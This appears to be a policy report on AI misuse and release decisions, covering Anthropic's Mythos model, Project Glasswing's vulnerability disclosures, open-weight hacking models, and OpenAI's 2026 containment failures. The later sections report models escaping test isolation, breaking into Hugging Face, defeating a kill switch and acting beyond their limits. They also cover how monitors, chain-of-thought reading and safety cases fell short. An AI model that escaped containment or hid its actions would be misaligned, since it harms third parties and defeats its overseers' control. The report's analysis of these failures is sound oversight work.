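But PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that these are complaints that "contained references" to AI. Someone who hears a cloned voice may never realise it, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its totals could be too low. They could also be too high, since a victim might mention AI because a scammer was selling shares in a fake AI company. The figures don't show how much the victims would have lost to the same criminals without AI, and they can't show a trend because this was the first such count.

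### Why nobody can calculate the harm per user

It would help the argument over release a great deal to know how much harm a model causes for every million people who use it. Nobody can work that out from the reports so far. The number of cases a developer finds depends on how hard it looks as well as on how much abuse there is:

detected cases = actual cases × share detected

Suppose a developer finds 50 operations one year and 100 the next. If it caught a tenth of all operations in the first year and a fifth in the second, there were 500 in both years and only the monitoring improved. If it caught a tenth in both years, the number of operations doubled from 500 to 1,000. Outsiders see only the 50 and the 100, and the developer doesn't know what share it caught either.

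The number of users is about as hard to determine. GTG-1002 ran many accounts at once, someone using a stolen key looks like an existing customer, and unauthorised resellers can put many people behind one account. Adding up several companies' reports doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people sometimes use different models at different stages of the same operation, so two developers might both count it, or both miss it because each sees only a small part.

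Companies also report on different things. Scams were the subject of several case studies in OpenAI's February report, but took up only about four of the nearly 150 pages in Anthropic's September report. Criminals may prefer ChatGPT for fraud, or Anthropic's investigators may have concentrated on spies and hackers. It's impossible to tell from the reports which explanation is right.

Even a complete list of operations would not show how much harm they caused. Anthropic says it cannot see what happens to an influence operation after it goes live, so it has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data. A thousand failed phishing emails may do less damage than one break-in at a hospital, so the average harm per user would depend heavily on a few severe cases. Release decisions also depend on marginal risk, which the list cannot show.

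A better estimate would probably have to start with the victims. Investigators could take a random sample of break-ins or frauds, find out how often the criminals had used AI, and compare the losses in those cases with losses in similar cases without AI. Developers would need to help by checking the investigators' evidence against their own logs, but there would usually be no such logs if the criminals had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

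## Claude Mythos and giving defenders a head start

Anthropic caught the spies who used Claude Code only after they had begun breaking into networks. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its earlier ones. To help likely victims prepare, it kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

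### From internal use to Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developer intends). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, describes "a striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic withheld the model because of its skill at hacking, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to.

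Withholding Claude Mythos from customers did not reduce the risk from its use inside Anthropic. The company wrote that staff used the model broadly, often with more permissions and less human involvement than they gave earlier models. In rare cases it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it occasionally seemed to hide that they had done so.

Outside tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was strong at hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that it succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The simulated network had no security staff defending it,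 so a well-defended company would be harder to take over. Epoch AI found that several of the tests showing parity between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had used an early version of Mythos Preview, less capable than the one partners received, which weakens the sceptics' case that GPT-5.5 was just as good.

Anthropic called the programme for these partners Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The programme started with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners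 could affect more than 100 million people.

In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The following month it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, to the public and limited Mythos 5 to vetted users. A government order briefly made both unavailable, and Mythos 5 then returned to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. So Anthropic withheld this class of model from the public entirely for only about two months. Since then it has mostly withheld the version with fewer safeguards.

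### The time between first ability and wide access

Glasswing relies on an idea that Pilz, Heim and Brown set out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As chips and training methods improve, a given ability gets cheaper to reach. The developers who spend the most reach it first, and those with less money follow. Suppose an ability costs $100 million to reach today and the cost halves every six months, so a group with $12.5 million could reach it in a year and a half. During that time, the leading developer knows what is coming, and others can prepare for it.

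Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines it as the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that using these buffers well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep people from ever getting dangerous abilities.

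A leading developer can easily waste the buffer, either by publishing the weights on the first day, which leaves no buffer, or by keeping the model secret, so that nobody uses the time. The developer can't extend the buffer much by itself, because the buffer ends when a rival catches up or a thief copies the weights.

### What the partners found, and what anyone fixed

Within about a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software that were rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model.

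Defenders could already find serious flaws without Mythos. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. Glasswing's contribution is therefore only the flaws its partners found that public models could not.

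Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free for anyone to read and reuse and is often maintained by volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6 percent to be real and 62.4 percent to be serious. If that sample is typical, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 75 of them.

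Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number, including that many reports were recent and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also conceded that the model was adding to the work of people who were already overloaded, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably includes only patched bugs, so it is weak evidence about those still unpatched.

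Patching had improved only modestly by November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the company's figures for flaws of every severity on 22 May: 1,596 reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

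Over those five and a half months, maintainers received roughly 650 reports a month and patched about 100. An average of about 3,000 reports were open, so they fixed around 3 percent of the backlog each month. The true rate could be higher, because more than half of the reported flaws had no outside check and some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed duplicates from the November totals, so the two dates are not perfectly comparable. The rate of fixes reaching users could be lower, because a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

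Business customers repaired code much faster than open-source projects did, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and careful coordination. Opus 4.7 was a public model, so defenders did some of the fastest repair work without any special access.

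### When delay lowers exposure

A small example shows how much depends on the rate of repair. It uses these assumptions:

- A model of Mythos Preview's ability could find 12,000 serious flaws in important software, and nobody adds new ones.
- Defenders with early access find 1,000 of them a month.
- Each month they fix a set share of the flaws they know about.
- Attackers have no comparable model until an open-weight rival arrives, after either 6 or 12 months.

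The table gives the number of flaws still open on the day the rival arrives.

| Share of known flaws fixed each month | Rival after 6 months | Rival after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 percent | about 11,000 | about 8,700 |
| 40 percent | about 7,400 | about 1,500 |

Delaying attackers by a few months has some value even if nobody fixes any flaws, but they will then have just as many ways in. If defenders fix 5 percent of flaws each month, a six-month lead closes fewer than a tenth of them. If they fix 40 percent each month, it closes well over a third, and another six months would close most of the rest.

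Six months is a realistic lead. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry estimated that the best open-weight model for hacking scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Open-source projects, which fixed about 3 percent of their backlog a month, are closer to the 5 percent row. Mozilla and other companies with paid security teams are probably closer to the 40 percent row, or above it.

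The example makes the slow case look better than it is, because it assumes that more reports lead to more repairs. A volunteer who can fix four bugs a month will still fix four if Anthropic reports forty. For projects that depend on such volunteers, finding flaws faster adds almost nothing, and paying for another maintainer would help more than a better model. Anthropic has a partnership to help maintainers process reports, and it plans to shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

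The example also assumes that the early users maintain all the important software. If half the flaws are in products whose makers have no access, those flaws stay unfixed however long the delay lasts. Releasing the model would let those makers start repairs at once, but attackers would get it at the same time.

### How long the lead lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Some commentators thought freely available models had already closed the gap. Uren (2026) argued this in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, and a warning that week from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries seemed to rest on the same belief.

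That was premature. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, the public model from February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached much the same result in July and estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI described this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

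Z.ai came much closer in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time it worked with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. The delay was a very short version of Glasswing. Going by Anthropic's average repair time, two weeks is about long enough to fix a flaw reported on the first day.

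On 29 September Anthropic said that the models it had been preparing for had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

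Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on the measure. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model nearly tied with Mythos Preview at building working exploits, succeeding in 50 of 410 attempts compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, however, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of about January or February, before Glasswing began. A broad index can hide a strength in one skill, and exploit-building is the skill that worried Anthropic most. Judged by exploit-building, the partners' lead lasted a little under five months, from the announcement in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Judged by the index, it would have lasted until October or November.

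Attackers also care about price. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable Claude models. A criminal who can run nearly twice as many attempts for the same money may accept a slightly weaker model.

### Defenders outside the programme

The most common complaint about Glasswing is about which organizations got access. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, described Glasswing at its start as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. These companies already had some of the best security teams in the world. A town hospital or a two-person software project probably needs more help but is less likely to be chosen.

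Z.ai used this complaint to promote its own model. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. One real case supports this argument. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped models broke into, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its own defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders who download the weights need no one's approval and don't have to send private data to another company. But the same article cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, so attackers can use it just as easily.

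Anthropic's best reply is that fixing shared software protects people who never use the model. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. A hospital gains more from a fix to that library than from having its own copy of the model, which it may not have the staff to run.

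This reply works less well for software that only one organisation uses, such as a hospital's own booking system. Partners also won't fix the hospital's settings, passwords or old machines. Anthropic accepts that access has to widen a great deal. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing, with about 200 partners, had reached at most a thousandth of them. Anthropic also offers security professionals its public models with some safeguards removed, and said in June that it would add models as capable as Mythos to that scheme.

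Widening access makes it harder to keep attackers out, because each new organisation brings staff and contractors whose passwords someone might steal. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Such a breach is embarrassing for a programme that relies on vetting, but much less serious than a theft of the weights, which would have permanently ended the defenders' head start.

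Others doubted the figures themselves. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. The security company VulnCheck found in June that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories but listed only 27 fixed flaws in its public record. The record also omitted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the only one that Anthropic's first Glasswing report had identified by its public catalogue number.

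Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It therefore publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing by itself. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. By November the list had 7,349 entries, including the FreeBSD flaw. The hashes make it hard for Anthropic to invent or improve a finding afterwards, but outsiders still can't judge the severity of flaws it has not yet revealed.

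### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Attackers have long had the advantage of needing only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. But defenders can scan a program before anyone uses it, and one repair can protect millions of machines. If a program has a limited number of flaws and its maker removes them as fast as AI can find them, an attacker with the same AI will eventually find none. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure in the end, but it admits that there are new risks while people find flaws faster than they fix them.

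Publishing a security fix can help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was before some users have received the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit recent Firefox versions by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Similar attempts against Google Chrome failed. The researchers made no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. They recommended keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them quickly. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but some hospital equipment may go years without an update.

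This weakens the case for a head start where updates are slow. Glasswing's partners produce many more fixes than before, and each one may show attackers where to look. The worked example counts a flaw as closed once someone fixes it, but the flaw is still open on any machine that nobody updates.

There is little public evidence so far on whether defenders or attackers are benefiting more. Epoch AI found a spike in reported flaws at 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and attributed part of it to flaws becoming easier to find. More reports could mean that defenders are fixing old flaws or that attackers have more flaws to exploit. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

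The lack of a catastrophe in the first month is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, which implied a wave of attacks almost at once. But a month is a short time, and investigators might discover a break-in without learning that GLM-5.3 had helped. The lack of a catastrophe also doesn't show that Glasswing was unnecessary, since its repairs could have helped prevent one.

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory argues that AI has sped up the contest between attackers and defenders, and that there is a limit to how long defenders can stay ahead just by being faster. One alternative is to limit the damage a successful attacker can do. For example, a mechanical pressure valve makes a water pump much harder to burst by hacking, whichever AI model the attacker uses. This work takes years, so defenders can start it but will rarely finish within a lead of five or six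 months.

### Withholding discoveries in cryptography

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to some discoveries as well. Their internal models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secure. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

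According to Digg's summary of a *New York Times* report, the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

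Her argument is consistent with the idea of an adaptation buffer. If a rival is likely to find the same weakness, keeping it secret helps only while people are using the time to replace the vulnerable systems. Slowing research would also slow the search for replacements, and laboratories in other countries would not have to comply.

It is harder to prepare in secret here than in Glasswing, though. Anthropic can tell one maintainer privately about one bug, but replacing a widely used encryption method requires engineers at thousands of companies to change their products, and sooner or later they will ask why. The change can take years, so a six-month lead would be far too short. An eavesdropper who records encrypted messages today may also be able to read them once the method fails. Epoch AI's estimate concerns hacking software, so it gives little idea of how soon a rival's model might make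 the same discovery.

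## Failures inside OpenAI before release

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it. Outsiders seldom learn much about the risks of such internal use, but in 2026 OpenAI published accounts of two cases of its own. In one, staff found faults in a research model available only to a limited group. The other was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

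### The long-running research model

OpenAI designed the research model, which refuted the 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, to work alone for very long periods. The company let a limited group of staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI reported on 20 July that during this trial the model sometimes acted outside the limits people had set for it. OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behavior, so the company paused access.

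The tests suited models that work for shorter periods. Many safety controls check one action at a time, so they can miss a series of individually acceptable steps that leads to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining their instructions in long sessions.

OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed what happened. To check these changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

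OpenAI gave no figures for the improvement. The comparison is also inexact, because a model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour when someone replays a task. Tests based on past failures are good at finding the same failures, but a model that works for even longer may fail in other ways.

### What a developer can learn from its own staff

OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It has a reasonable case, because few people had the model and the company could find the faults, withdraw access and fix them before anyone else was exposed. By contrast, when GPT-4o began flattering people, hundreds of millions of users had access to the faulty version.

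But this is an argument for small, closely watched trials. It doesn't show that a developer needs to sell a model to learn about it, since OpenAI discovered new kinds of failure without any customers. If anything, the episode weakens the claim that developers can learn about such failures only through public release.

Staff are still a poor substitute for the public in some respects, because they mostly want the model to work properly and know how to report a fault. A trial among staff will show little about how criminals would use the model or how it would respond to a lonely teenager. Such a trial is much better at revealing a tendency to ignore limits, which is mainly a loss-of-control problem, than at revealing misuse.

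One of the model's results from the trial reached a public contest for training small language models quickly. OpenAI soon withdrew it, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A better training recipe does little harm, but if the result had been a working attack on widely used software, OpenAI would have withdrawn it too late.

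One condition for learning from use is that developers act on what they find. By its own account, OpenAI met this condition only for the model in question. It had a monitor for long sessions by early July, but did not turn it on for a security test it ran that month.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it removed the filters that block such work for customers and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass the test.

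An unreleased research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, was also involved. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release", but a week later it said it had never intended to release the model.

Sol therefore had far fewer safeguards in the test than in the version on sale. The customers' version played no part in the intrusion, so keeping Sol from the public would not have protected Hugging Face. In the sum set out at the start, this harm counts entirely as risk inside the developer.

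Hugging Face suffered most of the damage. The models obtained some of its credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The incident could have been worse. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). It was probably a "deviation", the mildest degree of lost control on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, because the two companies contained it once they understood it. But the models broke into Hugging Face even without malice, and nobody had told them to attack it.

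Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's open-weight model only after Anthropic's Opus and Fable models had refused much of the work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work after the intrusion. Vetting takes time, so such a programme helps most if likely victims join before an attack.

### How long OpenAI failed to notice

The main dates, nearly all from OpenAI's technical report, are these:

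| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have compromised an internal system, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Security tests resume. |
| 8 July | Models in the tests reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | They break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
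| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network starts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

A developer doesn't necessarily monitor its own research better than it monitors its customers. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to realize that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had detected the intruder, stopped it and contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's systems had taken up to two weeks to flag the spies who used Claude Code. Those spies were trying to hide among paying customers, whereas OpenAI was running its own test on its own computers.

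On 27 June, OpenAI staff saw the activity, correctly identified its source and let it continue. The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood their significance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models are now so capable in so many ways that it is possible to lose track of how good they are at any one of them. This is worrying because the test was meant to measure one such ability.

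### Whether customers' safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI reports that the filters on its commercial service would have flagged the models' work on the test as unsafe. In its preliminary experiments, giving the models the standing instructions and software that customers use reduced their tendency to attack systems outside the test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that a separate reviewing model, which it recommends to customers for risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each session examined.

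These results are plausible, but OpenAI obtained them after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Hundreds of agents took part, so even a hundredfold reduction might have left a few, and one might have been enough to carry out the attack.

ExploitGym requires models to attack software, so a filter that blocks attacks would have stopped the test and left OpenAI knowing less about the model it was about to sell. Monitoring avoids this problem because it doesn't weaken the model. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff who used models for coding and on the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered all its other research.

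OpenAI says that the monitoring it introduced afterwards would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in if the people who received the alert had stopped the test, but in June they had received an alert and decided not to.

### METR's warning from 2025

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had warned about this kind of risk eighteen months earlier. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before public release. Such tests make sense for cars, toys and medicines because those products mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who have never used it, even before the company releases it.

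METR describes three ways this could happen:

- Someone could steal the model's weights and misuse them. Closing a public service ends misuse by its customers, but a trained model can be stolen for as long as the developer keeps it.
- Employees could misuse the model themselves, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model could pursue aims that nobody gave it, during training or internal use. It might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers.

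METR compares this to research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before anyone makes a product. It recommends that developers test models earlier, at the latest before wide internal use. It also recommends that they monitor their own use of the models, secure the weights before building anything stronger, and tell the public how they manage these risks. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, but not sufficient. It concedes that openness sometimes conflicts with security, since keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft.

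OpenAI's own rules allowed the problem to occur. The *Preparedness Framework* bars OpenAI from releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability to customers until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Safeguards during development become mandatory at the more severe "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A model that OpenAI never intended to sell could therefore reach High without going through the checks that protect customers.

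The events of 2026 are the first serious example of METR's third danger, though milder than METR imagined. The models acted to pass a test, and OpenAI has not reported that they copied their weights out of the company. The two cases give no evidence about theft by outsiders or misuse by staff, which remain plausible for other reasons.

The intrusion also complicates METR's advice to test earlier. OpenAI was doing what METR recommends, measuring a dangerous ability in a model that few people could use, and the test itself caused the harm. To learn the most a model can do, a developer has to remove its restraints and give it hard problems. Early tests therefore need containment strong enough for an ability the developer hasn't yet measured. METR's comparison with pathogens applies here, because a laboratory has to prepare for the worst microbe it might find in a sample.

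METR's call for openness looks stronger after the incident. In late July OpenAI said it had found only a small number of other cases in which its models had used other people's accounts. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by late September the company had acknowledged dozens more incidents, including leaks of ChatGPT users' private images and cyberattacks that affected American and Australian government websites. OpenAI may have learned more as it searched its records. But Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it.

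### The August announcement

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the intrusion in July, encrypted it and restricted access to it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The reasons were the intrusion and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

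During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring, requiring automated detectors to monitor every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as Sol used tools. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert was severe and staff could not show within another 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to stop the work.

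That rule reverses the decision of 27 June, when staff let a suspicious test continue. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry on, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. It also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much as the work it monitored, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

Much of the monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Fortune (2026) pointed out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere had found that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to give models little reason to hide their intentions. The models that attacked Hugging Face had written out their plans in their reasoning, so monitoring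 would probably have worked well on them, but it might not work on a model that had learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning.

### The second pause

The August measures failed within five weeks, when a model in training again reached the internet without permission on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October.

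OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the run, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe enough to go ahead. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that the argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed as well. A safety case depends on its assumptions being true, and a capable model may be better than its developers at finding one that is false.

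Kahn's conclusion that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient is hard to dispute. But the harm OpenAI reported this time was much smaller, and it told the public five days after the event. The company also stopped its most valuable work twice in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it expects to do so again. The two pauses are better evidence that OpenAI is willing to act on what it learns than any statement of principle, though it made both under heavy public pressure.

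### The November rules

On 18 November OpenAI set out fuller rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. This answers METR's main complaint, because it puts a check before internal use as well as before public release.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet connection. This is less of a change than it sounds, because OpenAI had also meant to keep the models off the live internet in the July test and the September run. The rule's value depends on whether the barrier holds. OpenAI says its strongest models now test the barrier continually, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has got online.

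OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes and the decision to halt another 30, so people would account for nearly all of the delay. An hour would have been quick enough in July, when the models needed several hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. But stopping jobs faster would not have helped if staff had again decided that a warning was harmless.

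### What OpenAI has done and what it has promised

Several of the measures that OpenAI described as unfinished in August and September had appeared by November, at least by its own account.

| Promised or under way | Position in November |
|---|---|
| A company-wide tool for halting tests (August) | OpenAI announced Control Room, which tracks and stops AI jobs, on 9 November. |
| Monitoring wherever models use tools (August) | OpenAI says it covers all internal uses of this kind. |
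| Continual attacks by its own models on its containment (August) | OpenAI says these are running. |
| Safety cases for advanced training (September) | OpenAI says it has introduced them. Making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power remains a hope. |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still writing the framework for them. The review before each stage is now a rule, but it is too new to have much of a record. A useful test would be whether the review ever stops OpenAI's own staff from using a finished model.

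The evidence is strongest for the intrusion itself. Hugging Face published its own forensic analysis, and OpenAI let outsiders examine the models' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices with access to more than a thousand unedited transcripts. The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

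They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, the claims in its technical report or its planned repairs. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the new safeguards. Outsiders can sometimes detect a failure from its effects. In September the research group Transluce said that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th, the same weekend as the incident that led to the second pause. OpenAI had not replied to Fortune's questions when Kahn wrote about it.

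## GPT-6 Astra, released above the highest cyber threshold

In August 2026, tests showed that OpenAI's next commercial model, Astra, was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was still repairing its research systems after that intrusion. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model publicly as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

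### High and Critical

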